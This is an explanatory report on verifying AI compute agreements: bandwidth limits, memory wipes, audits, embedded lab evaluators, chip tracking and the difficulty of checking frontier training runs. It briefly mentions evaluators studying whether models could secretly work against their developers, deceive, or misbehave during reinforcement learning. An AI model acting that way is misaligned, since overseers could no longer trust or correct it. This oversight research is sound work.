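Some memory can't be wiped because it has to hold the program that carries out the wipe. Amodo Design expects this and other unwipeable memory to total less than 1 GiB, if it can build a small enough operating system that still includes the drivers for the AI chips. That is about a thousandth of the size of a model with a trillion one-byte weights. But solid-state drives also contain spare memory that the computer can't normally address, and the firm hasn't worked out how to erase the memory in network switches.

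The bandwidth limit determines how often wipes are needed. Suppose the parties want to keep a machine from receiving more than 10 GB, or 1% of the trillion-weight model, between wipes. At 10 MB per second, it would receive that much in 17 minutes, which is less time than the wipe itself takes. At one megabit per second it would take 22 hours, so a daily wipe would be about enough. Nobody has established that 1% is the right threshold, but the calculation suggests that memory wipes are practical only with a strict bandwidth limit.

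### Which method gives the most for its cost?

| | Cost to inference | What the verifier must trust | What a passed check supports |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Power meter | Almost none for the meter itself | The meter, and separate evidence that the declared work ran | A weak upper limit on hidden work, unless the verifier also knows the clock speed and re-runs the declared work |
| Bandwidth limit | Small for text, potentially large for images and video | The network equipment, and the inspectors who look for other connections | Ordinary training across groups would be extremely slow |
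| Memory wipe | An estimated 3% for a daily wipe without drives, plus checking and reloading | A complete list of the memory, the time limit, and the hash function | Little or no earlier data remained in the memory it covered |

Bandwidth limits look like the best of the three methods to adopt early. They cost little, both sides can inspect the equipment, and training needs so much more bandwidth than text inference that a strict limit leaves some margin for training methods that need less. Memory wipes would strengthen these limits, but someone first needs to demonstrate a full wipe on a modern AI server. Power meters are cheap enough to install as well, but current evidence suggests that a normal reading should do little to reassure a verifier.

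These methods suit a rule that allows a data center to do inference but not training. If the rule allows training under certain conditions, the prover needs its fast connections and must keep its checkpoints through any memory wipe. The verifier would be left with the power meter, which can't distinguish a permitted training run from a forbidden one that uses the same amount of energy.

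## Inspectors, auditors and insiders, and methods used in layers

The engineers who set up a training run can usually tell whether it is permitted, which a verifier can't determine from a power meter. A verifier can draw on what people know by auditing the company, placing evaluators inside it, inspecting its buildings, interviewing its staff, or giving them a safe way to report violations. Governments can also use their intelligence services. These methods need little new technology, and they are the main way to find data centers that the prover has kept secret.

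### Audits and assurance levels

An auditor examines a company's systems and records under a contract. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) argue that audits should cover the whole company, because even unreleased models can cause harm. They want auditors to interview staff and to see training processes, governance records and records of how computing power is allocated. The allocation records are especially useful for verifying training, because an auditor can compare them with the training runs the company has declared.

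The paper proposes four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), so that readers of an audit know how much the auditor took on trust:

| Level | What the auditor does | Reliance on the company's word | Status in January 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| AAL-1 | Examines a particular system for a limited time | Heavy | The best of current practice, and the proposed baseline for frontier AI |
| AAL-2 | Sees more non-public information and assesses risks across the company | Less | A near-term goal for the most advanced developers |
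| AAL-3 | Examines systems and processes with fewer assumptions | Less again | Not yet feasible |
| AAL-4 | Verifies continuously, by methods that withstand deception | Auditors can rule out any major deception | Not yet feasible |

A customer or insurer might be satisfied with AAL-2, but a rival state would probably want AAL-4, because a determined liar could still escape detection at the lower levels.

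Audits cost more at higher levels, and the company under audit often pays. To protect the auditor's independence, Brundage and colleagues propose disclosure of financial ties, standard contract terms that keep companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and the companies they audit. They also want findings to expire when the facts behind them change, which can happen within days.

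Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) found that outside evaluators often get limited access to models, limited information and little time, which can make their results less rigorous.

### Evaluators who work inside the labs

An embedded evaluator works inside the company and can follow a model while it is still in training. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (October 15, 2026) announced such an arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier AI models. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto their findings, but it can require narrowly defined redactions. METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers.

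Customer data, legally privileged information and the models' architecture are off limits to the evaluators. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* ("Six independent evaluators move into Anthropic") explains that the company fears the architecture could leak because evaluators may also work for its competitors. Anthropic says it generally tries to share such details, after internal approval, when the stakes justify it. An evaluator who doesn't know the architecture can't replay a training step, so this access is better suited to judging the company's conduct than to checking its training records.

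METR has the highest of three planned levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest. Evaluators at that level study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish.

OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman also promised "employee-like access" in September. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire as assessors. Their assignments are narrower than Altman's promise suggested. METR will look for misbehavior in one large reinforcement learning run. Apollo has six people and four months to study whether models could secretly work against their developers. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of OpenAI's tests for behavior such as deception. Goodfire will study the inner workings of models, mainly for OpenAI's researchers.

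OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask assessors to delay publication. Zvi quotes the terms for Apollo in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. OpenAI may not ask for a redaction just because a finding is unfavorable, but its redactions can include the evidence behind a conclusion. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say if OpenAI declines to confirm something.

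Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that if Apollo is approached by an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance, it must involve the company before any substantive conversation. That would discourage the people a verifier most wants to hear from. Assessors also cannot read the company's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to more employees and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them over time.

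A separate METR review of Anthropic, published in November, illustrates what good access can uncover. METR analyzed about 11 weeks of internal data and interviewed employees, according to Boston 25 News' *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*. It estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, and judged that the company's public risk report understated the acceleration. An agreement to pace AI development would depend on facts like these, which would be hard to get from chip-based or proof-based methods.

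Anthropic's redactions kept METR from publishing more detailed estimates, so readers have to trust METR's judgment of evidence they can't see. In a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check, but argued that full details would help others go faster. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), based on a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, partly addresses the problem by stating whether the companies withheld anything important to its conclusions.

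Whether METR deserves this trust is disputed. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that it has too few staff, that it is too close to Anthropic, and that Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. It accepts no payment for its evaluations, though the companies give it free use of their models.

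Anthropic does pay another evaluator, the consulting firm Accenture. Anthropic itself says pooled or government funding would be better, as Stanciuc points out in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (2026). Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion over five years to build capacity for such work, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026).

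Expert time may be a greater constraint than money. After the July hacking incident, three outside researchers spent six days at OpenAI's offices. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) reports that they had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered less reliable than human researchers.

### Tests that keep both sides' secrets

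An auditor may also have secrets. If a company sees the questions in a safety test, it can train its model to pass. In 2024, the nonprofit OpenMined, Anthropic and what is now the UK AI Security Institute tried out a way to run a test without either side showing the other its material. Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, in *Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, describe the procedure:

1. Each side put its real material on its own server and gave the other a fake version in the same format.
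2. A researcher used the fake versions to write the test program.
3. Both sides inspected the program and the rules for what it could output, and signed their approval.
4. An NVIDIA H100 in a protected area of a cloud server received the real model and questions in encrypted form, and attestation confirmed which program it would run.
5. The program ran, the researcher received the results, and the server shut down the protected area.

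The whole process took 28 minutes and 3 seconds. Transferring the material, running the test and returning the results took 1 minute and 11 seconds of that. Most of the rest was spent writing the program and agreeing to it, even though everybody was on the same call. A real audit would take much longer, because the demonstration used the small, public GPT-2 model in place of Anthropic's and only five rows of test data. The code also revealed the model's architecture.

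OpenMined's *PySyft used for first double-blind evaluation of a proprietary, frontier-class AI model* describes a later test in which both sides had real secrets to protect. The evaluators, AVERI and Singapore's AI safety institute, tested Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite on unpublished questions without seeing the model's weights or revealing the questions or answers to Google.

Both sides still had to trust the protected hardware and whoever checked its signed reports. The procedure also tests only the model the company supplies. The company would need a different method to show that this is the model it uses, or that it trained the model as declared.

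### Inspections, interviews and whistleblowers

| Method | Main cost | Who must be trusted | What it can find |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Site inspection | Inspectors, escorts and interruptions | Inspectors, by both sides | Extra chips, unlisted cables, broken seals |
| Interviews | Time of staff and interviewers | Interviewers, and staff to tell the truth | Contradictions between accounts |
| Whistleblower program | A secure channel and protection for informants | Informants, and whoever assesses their reports | Anything an insider knows about |
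| Satellite images | Images and analysts | The analysts | Large buildings, cooling equipment and power lines |
| Chip sales records | A registry and spot checks | Chip makers, sellers and inspectors | Missing chips |
| Secret intelligence | Agents, hacking and interception | The agency that reports the findings | Potentially any violation |

Inspectors can check the physical conditions that other methods depend on, such as whether every cable passes through a tap, but they can't tell what a chip is computing by looking at it. The prover also has to worry that inspectors will steal secrets or sabotage equipment. Baker and colleagues note that in nuclear arms control, host-country representatives accompany inspectors at all times.

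Interviewers can question employees separately and look for inconsistencies. This works only if the people who know about a violation are bad at lying. Baker and colleagues suggest that better lie detection technology might help, but warn that governments could abuse it.

A whistleblower program depends on how many people know about the violation and how loyal they are. If each of $n$ people has an independent chance $p$ of reporting it, the chance that at least one does is

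$$1-(1-p)^n$$

If each person independently has a $p = 1\%$ chance of revealing a secret, a secret shared by 200 people comes out 87% of the time, and one shared by 20 people comes out 18% of the time. In practice, these chances aren't independent, since a government can choose loyal staff and threaten all their families at once. AI may also reduce the number of people a secret project needs. METR attributed much of Anthropic's faster progress to help from AI.

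Potential informants also watch what happens to others. In October 2026, OpenAI fired three safety researchers who had been closely involved in METR's investigation of the July incident. Zvi warns that this could discourage others from talking to outside assessors. OpenAI says it did not fire them for speaking out. Baker and colleagues propose narrow, non-public reporting channels, which would let an employee alert a verifier without publishing the company's secrets. Employees would still have to believe that the channel was safe.

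### Finding hidden data centers

Proofs, attestation, taps and power meters give evidence only about work or computers that the prover has disclosed. To find a secret data center, the verifier has to look for the building, its chips or the people who work there.

Baker and colleagues propose tracking AI chips from the factory to their destruction. A verifier would pick chips at random from the manufacturers' records and check where they are and who owns them. Suppose a prover has diverted 5,000 of 4 million chips, or 0.125%, to a secret site. By the usual sampling rule, about 2,400 checks would give a 95% chance of picking at least one. If the prover needed to divert only the 314 chips in Shavit's example, the verifier would need about 38,000 checks.

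The calculation assumes that the records are complete. A chip that left the factory secretly can't be sampled, so the verifier also has to monitor the factories. The prover also must not have time to bring a missing chip back from the secret site for inspection. Honest owners lose chips or keep poor records, so one missing chip is weak evidence of a secret data center.

Satellite images are better at finding large sites than small ones. An H100-class chip draws about 700 watts, and perhaps twice that with its share of the server and cooling. At the higher figure, 100,000 chips would draw about 140 megawatts, which is hard to hide, but 5,000 chips would draw only 7 megawatts, about as much as an ordinary factory might use. The 314 chips would need less than half a megawatt. A prover could also divide a run among several small sites. Baker and colleagues treat satellite images and public information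 as supplements because they are less robust than other methods.

Intelligence agencies can combine such clues with intercepted messages, hacked files and informants, and they don't need the prover's permission. But other countries can't easily check what an agency reports, and the agency may have to choose between keeping its source secret and convincing anyone else. If the agreement has many members, a violation that only one of them can confirm may not lead to a joint response.

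Hidden data centers could be made less useful if chips stopped working without regular approval from the verifier, because a prover couldn't run them secretly for long. But the prover must be unable to break such locks, and chips without them would be unaffected. Baker and colleagues therefore expect that the verifier would first have to track down chip factories, and perhaps older clusters, by less technical means.

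### The six layers

Baker and colleagues combine most of these methods into six layers. The first relies on the AI chips, the next two on devices attached to them, and the last three on people.

| Layer | Relies on | How it checks known computers | How it deals with hidden ones |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1. Security features in AI chips | Chips | The chips sign records of their work | The chips refuse to run without approval |
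| 2. Network taps | Attached devices | The verifier compares traffic with the declared work | Chip tracking or locked server enclosures |
| 3. Analog sensors, such as power meters | Attached devices | The verifier re-runs some declared work and compares the total with the measurements | Chip tracking or locked server enclosures |
| 4. Whistleblower programs | People | Insiders report violations | Insiders reveal the site |
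| 5. Interviews | People | Interviewers find contradictions | Interviewers find contradictions |
| 6. National intelligence | People | Agencies collect evidence | Agencies look for the site |

The layers are supposed to back each other up, but they are least independent when used to detect hidden data centers (the last column). The first three layers all depend on knowing where chips are made and where they go, which requires inspectors, honest sellers or intelligence work. Six layers may therefore provide much less backup against hidden data centers than against false training records.

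### What independence is worth

Suppose three layers each have a 50% chance of detecting a particular violation, and their failures are independent. The chance that all three miss it is

$$\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}\times\tfrac{1}{2}=\tfrac{1}{8}$$

The three layers together therefore detect it 87.5% of the time. Six such layers would miss it only one time in 64.

Now suppose that all the layers depend on the same chip vendor, and that there is a chance $q$ that the prover has obtained the vendor's secret keys and can defeat every layer at once. Each layer on its own still detects the violation half the time, so it must do better than that when the keys are safe. The chance that $n$ layers all miss the violation is

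$$q+(1-q)\left(1-\frac{0.5}{1-q}\right)^n$$

| Chance of a shared failure | Missed by one layer | Missed by three layers | Missed by six layers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 50% | 12.5% | 1.6% |
| 10% | 50% | 17.9% | 10.7% |
| 25% | 50% | 27.8% | 25.1% |
| 40% | 50% | 40.3% | 40.0% |

If there is a 40% chance of a failure shared by all the layers, adding two layers reduces the chance of a miss by only about 10 percentage points, compared with 37.5 if the layers fail independently. Adding more layers can't bring the chance of a miss below 40%.

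Methods that rely on the same inspectors can also fail together. If one team installs the taps, checks the seals on the power meters and interviews the staff, a prover that bribes the team may defeat all three. Whistleblower programs and interviews also tend to fail together, because a government that can frighten employees into silence can probably make them lie to an interviewer. A verifier would do better to use separate suppliers and teams, even if each is a little less capable than the best one available.

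Extra layers also help only if they cover the same way of cheating. A prover who cheats will choose the method least likely to be detected, so more checks on the training record don't help if only one weak layer can find a hidden data center.

### Can several weak methods replace a strong one?

Several methods used together can often cost less than a single method. Tapping a data center's outside connections, replaying 1% of a run in a sealed room and running a whistleblower program could well cost less in total than attestation, and would certainly cost less than a proof of the entire run. Attestation adds roughly 10–13% to the cost of training in the best tests.

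Combining methods also reduces how much the verifier has to trust any one of them, because one working method that covers a violation is enough to catch it. The prover's secrets, however, are safe only if none of the methods leaks them. If each of three methods has an independent 5% chance of leaking the model, the chance that at least one does is about 14%. A company might therefore prefer a single expensive method to three cheap ones that all let outsiders near its weights.

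False alarms add up in the same way. If each method raises a false alarm against an honest prover in 5% of years, three methods together raise at least one in about 14% of years. The parties could require two of the three methods to agree before making an accusation, which would cut false accusations to about 0.7% of years. But if each method detects half of all violations, this rule also detects only half, the same as a single method.

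A staged response, like the one Cankaya wants for failed checks, makes better use of weak evidence, because a result from a single method could prompt an inquiry without causing a diplomatic crisis. In Baker and colleagues' version, the verifier first asks for an explanation, then investigates more closely, and demands a temporary shutdown only if the answers are unsatisfactory.

For a company audit, a combination of cheap methods is probably already the better choice. Resident evaluators can compare internal records with public claims, attestation can confirm which model is serving users, and employees can report what both have missed. A moderate chance of detection may also be enough to deter a company. Between rival states, additional checks on known data centers soon stop helping, because the prover can move the work to a hidden one. Additional money is then probably better spent on chip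 tracking and intelligence than on another device for machines in known data centers.

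## Why large training runs cannot yet be checked cheaply with little trust

Nobody has tried any of these methods on a training run close to the size of the largest ones. The methods are new and have had little funding. Large training runs are also inherently harder to check than inference, and newer ways of training have made them even harder to check.

### The largest demonstrations

Llama 3.1 is an older model, but its training run is well documented. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues cite about $3.8 \times 10^{25}$ operations on 16,384 H100 chips. Lucid Computing's *Traffic Shaping for Workload Classification*, a design brief from a company that develops verification systems, says the chips ran at 38–43% of their peak speed. At 40%, the run would have taken about ten weeks, or close to a million steps at 6.2 seconds each.

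Comparable figures for a frontier run in 2026 don't seem to be public. Lucid Computing models a hypothetical run of $10^{27}$ operations, which would occupy about 32,000 newer chips for three months. An AI model produced the analysis, which is for a model with 60 trillion weights, ten times what the company takes to be the current frontier size. A model of the current frontier size would need about $10^{26}$ operations to train on the same amount of text. A real run may fall between the two, but this is a guess.

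| | Weights | Chips | Extent |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Replay | 2 billion in pre-training (Liu and Sharma), 14 billion in fine-tuning (ReplayAudit) | 2 H100s in the pre-training test | 2,100 steps in the fine-tuning test |
| Zero-knowledge proof | 13 billion, of which only a small add-on changes (VeriLoRA) | 1 A100 | One step |
| Attestation | 41 billion | 8 B200s | Steps of about 16 seconds |
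| Power meter | One layer of a model with 6.9 billion | 1 A100 | Laboratory measurements |
| Network tap | No model | None, only a simulation | 39 megabits per second |
| Memory wipe | No model | A Raspberry Pi | 2 GB of memory and one drive |
| Llama 3.1 | 405 billion | 16,384 H100s | About ten weeks |
| Lucid Computing's modeled run | 60 trillion | About 32,000 | Three months |

Attestation has come closest, in a speed test on a model with a tenth of Llama's weights and about one two-thousandth of its chips.

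### Terabytes of state, megabytes of input

To re-run a language model's answer, a verifier needs the model, the program and the prompt. The model and program stay the same for billions of requests, so the prover can commit to them once and a checking room can load them once. Only the prompt changes, and at about four bytes of text per token, even a million-token prompt is only about 4 MB.

A training step starts from the result of the step before. To re-run a randomly chosen step, the verifier needs the weights and optimizer state from exactly that point in the run. For a model the size of Llama 3.1, that is about 4 TB:

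$$\frac{4\ \text{TB of training state}}{4\ \text{MB of input}} = 1{,}000{,}000$$

To let a verifier check one training step, the prover has to deliver 4 TB of data, a billion times the size of an ordinary thousand-token prompt. Checking 10,000 steps, which is 1% of a million-step run, requires 40,000 TB. Sending that much data over a link that carries 10 GB per second takes 46 days. The inputs for 10,000 very long prompts would take four seconds over the same link.

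A training step also takes far more computation than answering a request. One of Llama's steps covered about 16 million tokens and took about $4 \times 10^{19}$ operations, roughly 50,000 times as many as a request of a thousand tokens. A checking room with 128 H100s would need about 13 minutes to repeat the step, but only a fraction of a second to repeat the request.

A false step also does more harm than a false answer because it affects all later weights. Even if the prover replaced the whole model between two steps, 10,000 random checks would have only a 1% chance of finding the false step.

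### Mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and hidden traffic

Llama 3.1 uses all its weights for every token. Many newer models are mixtures of experts, in which a router picks a few experts for each token. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues give the example of Kimi K2, which has about a trillion weights but uses only about 32 billion for each token. A training step over the same number of tokens takes about a thirteenth as many operations as it does for Llama 3.1, but involves about 2.5 times as much state. The verifier therefore has to move about 30 times as much data for each operation it re-runs.

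Routing also makes it harder to accept small differences between the original run and the re-run. If two experts are nearly tied, a rounding difference can send a token to the other one, which has entirely different weights. *AViD Workshop 2026* lists routing among the reasons outputs can be hard to reproduce. A prover can record the router's choices so that the re-run follows them, but the verifier then has to check that those choices were genuine. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) points out that routing also causes problems for rules that count operations. Kimi K2, for example, looks like a model with 32 billion weights when measured by operations per token.

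Reinforcement learning creates different problems because it consists largely of inference and the model generates its training data during the run. To make an update repeatable, the prover must record which version of the model produced each practice answer and what score the answer received. If the model searched the web, the prover must also save the search results, since the same search may return different results later.

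In one way, reinforcement learning is easier to check than ordinary training, because each practice answer is a small unit that a verifier can re-run separately. However, the model changes with every update, so the verifier can't load the weights once and use them for billions of checks, as it can with a model that serves customers.

Developers can also spread a run over several data centers. Every site then needs its own recording equipment, and one unmonitored site can send updates that nobody can replay. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* compares splitting a run this way to splitting bank transfers to stay below a reporting threshold. Scher and Thiergart therefore doubt that verifiers can safely ignore sites with only hundreds or a few thousand AI chips.

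Taps between servers also miss the traffic inside each one. Baker and colleagues say that tapping all the traffic between chips would mean redesigning hardware that is proprietary or comes in the same package as the chips. The taps miss more traffic when the machines are larger, and a modern rack can link 72 chips internally. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues discuss using trusted execution on the GPUs to cover these links, but the verifier would then have to trust the chip vendor again.

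Taps and attestation can also interfere with each other. Confidential computing encrypts traffic between chips, and Baker and colleagues note that a tap is useful only if the traffic is unencrypted or the prover shares the key.

### A true record of one run doesn't exclude another

Even if Meta had proved every step of its Llama run, a verifier would not know whether the same chips had done anything else. At peak speed, 16,384 H100s could perform about $9.5 \times 10^{25}$ operations in ten weeks, and the declared run accounts for $3.8 \times 10^{25}$. The difference is about one and a half times the number of operations in the declared run.

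Most of that difference was probably unusable, because chips spend much of their time waiting for data. But the verifier has to work out how much, and Baker and colleagues list this as an open research problem. Training software also repeats some calculations to save memory, so a chip may perform more operations than the run requires even when the developer is hiding nothing. Scher and Thiergart warn that these extra operations could make hidden work harder to detect.

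In a large fleet, even a small accounting error can leave enough computing capacity for forbidden training runs. If the verifier can account for 95% of the capacity of 100,000 H100s, the remaining 5,000 chips can perform about $6 \times 10^{25}$ operations a year, enough for six forbidden runs of $10^{25}$ operations each.

The verifier could avoid this accounting by making a second run physically impractical. Scher and Thiergart point out that if a group of chips has too little bandwidth to take part in a large run, it doesn't matter how efficiently the group does its declared work. At the AViD workshop, Mauricio Baker of RAND outlined a related idea based on memory challenges or proofs of erasure.

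Neither approach helps if the second run takes place elsewhere. The prover could copy a checkpoint from the declared run to a hidden site and continue training there, and the record of the declared run would still be accurate. An extra 1% of Llama's training would take 1,000 H100s about 11 days.

### Telling training from inference

If a rule allows inference but not training, the verifier must tell them apart, but both consist mostly of matrix multiplications. An inspector could read the code, though the prover might disguise it. Baker and colleagues list analyzing disguised code as another open problem.

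*Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (2026) tries to identify computing workloads from physical signals. One of its rules detects training by the change in the signal when the optimizer updates the weights. The researchers set the threshold so that the rule raised no false alarms on their genuine recordings of inference and non-AI work. For models with 13 to 20 billion weights, they had to shorten the training cycle to fit it into a five-second recording. Each of Llama's training steps took about six seconds, so a five-second recording could miss the update.

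A prover can also change how training looks to a verifier. Scher and Thiergart suspect that slowing training by 20% might be enough to make it resemble inference, and a state could easily tolerate that slowdown.

Training and inference are also starting to merge. Reinforcement learning includes inference, and some inference services load small fine-tuned add-ons for individual customers. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* warns that the distinction may become too unreliable to base rules on.

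### Proofs of compartmentalization

Reuter and colleagues (2026) propose a different test in *Verifiable constraints on frontier training via proofs of compartmentalization*. They call a workload compartmentalized if it splits into small, separate pieces and each output can be reproduced from a fixed model and program, a small input and a limited amount of computation. They argue that inference is naturally compartmentalized and that frontier training can't be.

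For example, suppose each piece is limited to 4 MB of input and $10^{18}$ operations. A million-token request to a model the size of Llama 3.1 just fits. Reproducing the finished model from its starting weights would require input that includes all 15.6 trillion tokens of training text, or about 62 TB. That is more than 15 million times the input limit, and the number of operations would be 38 million times its limit.

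The prover could divide the run into single steps, but each step needs the 4 TB of state that the previous one produced. This state counts as input because it is not part of the fixed model, and it exceeds the input limit by a factor of a million. The verifier doesn't have to understand the program, because the limits apply only to the sizes of the inputs and outputs and the amount of computing. This should make it easier to keep the prover's code and weights secret.

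Reuter and colleagues argue that a data center couldn't pass their protocols during a frontier run even if it used training algorithms designed to cheat. Scher and Thiergart once allowed for a 10,000-fold reduction in the data that training sends between groups of chips. Even if a prover could shrink the entire training state by that much, each step would still exceed the limit a hundredfold. This gives Reuter and colleagues' argument some support, but nobody can rule out better algorithms.

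The test works less well for small changes. An add-on with 10 million weights has a training state of about 100 MB, only 25 times the limit in this example. Reinforcement learning is also difficult, because generating each practice answer is ordinary inference. If the prover may replace the fixed model every few minutes, it can generate all its practice answers within the rules. The parties would therefore have to agree on how often the model may change and which new models to allow.

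Lucid Computing proposes cruder limits that don't involve re-running anything. Each rack would get just enough bandwidth for inference, and a router would send requests to racks at random, so that racks couldn't easily pass training data to one another. The training state of the model with 60 trillion weights would fill the fast memory of at least 36 racks, and the company estimates that training it under these limits would take at least 350 times as much computing as usual. The company hasn't yet built the system or tested it against attackers.

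The limits would do much less to stop smaller runs. By the company's figures, one rack has enough fast memory to hold the training state of a model with about 1.7 trillion weights. In about 13 months, the same rack could perform $10^{25}$ operations without sending anything over the network, reaching the level at which the EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing systemic risk.

### How long it might take

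| Source | Estimate | Main assumptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Scher and Thiergart, 2024 | Under a year for registries of chip use, at least two years for secure re-running or flexHEG, and perhaps three to five for guarantees built into AI chips | Strong political will |
| *Verification for International AI Governance*, 2025 | A few years for rules on AI work in data centers | Serious effort, new monitoring devices and a jointly verified data center |
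| Baker and colleagues, 2025 | No figure in years | Substantial progress on their list of open problems, then tests by expert attackers before mass production |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026 | About 36 months for a deployable proof of concept | Solutions to 13 open problems, and only for training that uses every weight for every token |
| Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues, 2026 | Six to ten years for custom verification chips | The full cycle from specification to installation across clusters |

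The 36 months and the six to ten years are not directly comparable, because the first ends with a proof of concept and the second includes manufacturing, certification and installation. A frontier developer would also need the design to support mixtures of experts, reinforcement learning and multiple data centers. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say these could be added to their design without starting again, which may be right, but adding them would probably take more time.

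Scher and Thiergart's shorter estimates depend heavily on access, because governments that let inspectors enter data centers and read code can do without some of the missing technology. *Verification for International AI Governance* makes pessimistic assumptions about technology and politics, but its estimate of a few years counts only from when governments make a serious effort. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, which published it, describes its outlook as cautiously optimistic.

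Work in 2026 has improved the outlook for verifying inference more than for verifying training. FlashProve made proofs of a model's answers much faster, and *Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* estimates that a year would be enough to deploy bandwidth limiters and probably a system for re-running sampled outputs. In May, the AViD workshop still listed proof of the amount of computing used in training as a direction for future research.

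The network device that Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues need is also still missing. In November, Xia and colleagues noted that researchers had proposed using network cards to observe training traffic, but that no published design hashed the model's numbers as they passed through. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues say their central engineering problem is matching those numbers to the packets on the cable. Their 36-month estimate therefore seems to depend on the same missing parts as it did in June.

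### Is the rest only engineering and money?

Some researchers think more work could overcome most of these obstacles. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues argue that proofs of training are impractical because of how people have built them so far, and that the difficulty isn't fundamental. Baker and colleagues found a plausible answer to every implementation problem they identified.

Funding has been small. Baker and colleagues count $4.1 million in grants for flexHEG research in 2024 and an expected $2–10 million for hardware-based mechanisms in 2025. Training a model like Llama 3.1 costs $60–120 million, according to published estimates. Baker and colleagues also found that most of the specific research problems they describe were receiving little or no work in early 2025, partly because security researchers rarely consider cases where the chip designer, the cloud provider and the customer all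 collude.

Money could pay for the tap in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, larger tests of replay, and installation. Installation would be a big job because close monitoring might need a device on every AI chip, and NVIDIA alone was expected to ship 1.5–2 million H100s in 2024. But a verifier also needs a dependable way to detect code and data designed to fool a partial re-run, and an agreed test for training. These are unsolved research problems that a bigger budget might not solve. The view that verification is an engineering problem is much more convincing for inference than for a frontier training run.

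### Tracking chips instead

Another view is that governments can limit AI development by controlling chips, without checking training runs in detail. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares verification and enforcement policies in eight proposals for international agreements, one of which lists up to a hundred policies. Scher and Thiergart favor tracking chips over searching for secret data centers. Only a few companies make advanced chips, so the supply chain is easier to monitor. Inspectors could also start counting the chips in known data centers immediately if governments let them in.

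Tracking the location of chips works well for verifying a simple rule. If the parties agree to switch off most of their AI chips, inspectors can count the chips and confirm that they draw no power. An agreement could also cap the number of chips each side owns. But these rules would also prevent useful inference. If the parties keep their chips running, a list of locations doesn't show what the chips are used for.

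*There is no need for mutually trusted chips* argues that even knowing the total computing used for training, or the ratio of training to inference, would reveal little about compliance with more specific rules. For example, a verifier could know that a run used $10^{25}$ operations without knowing whether it used forbidden data.

Limits on chips also weaken as training becomes more efficient. If the computing power needed for a given model halves every year, a run that takes 314 chips today will take about 40 in three years, and 40 missing chips are much harder to find. The parties could restrict research into better training methods, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes some ways to verify such a restriction that aren't ready to use. Splitting training across many small sites makes the problem worse. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of its recent workshop papers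 covers one on how far such training threatens limits on computing, and another on how states could lose the option to govern AI if they wait too long.

Chip tracking is still needed to find undeclared data centers, but it can replace detailed verification only if the agreement is simple enough to enforce by counting chips.

### Starting with inference

A third proposal is to verify inference first. In the discussion of Cankaya's *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute*, one commenter says this probably makes sense and that audits of finished models can fill the gap until training verification is ready. *AViD Workshop 2026* reports similar interest in using inference as a testing ground for verification, partly because companies want inference verification anyway. An AI developer can use it to check that nobody inside the company has tampered with its model.

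These methods might also be more useful to governments in an international agreement than at home. Ansari rates attested inference, signed records of the tools a model uses, and attested tests of its abilities as supporting measures under domestic law, but as main tools in an agreement between countries. IFP recommends that the United States use its AI talks with China to start preparing verification measures, which could begin with methods like these.

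The technical case for verifying inference before training is strong because inference is much easier to sample and re-run. A verifier would also learn how to handle false alarms before judging a training run worth hundreds of millions of dollars.

Audits of finished models are a weaker substitute for checking the training itself. An auditor can test what a model does but can't reliably work out how the developer trained it, and Scher and Thiergart warn that tests may miss many important properties. A company that uses its best model only for internal research might also never submit it for an audit.

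How much this matters depends on the agreement. If large training runs may continue under conditions, such as limits on data or reinforcement learning, verifying inference leaves most of those conditions unchecked. It covers much more if the parties have agreed to pause large runs, because a data center that can show it uses nearly all its capacity to answer requests with approved models has little left for training. The verifier can then concentrate on finding chips it doesn't know about.
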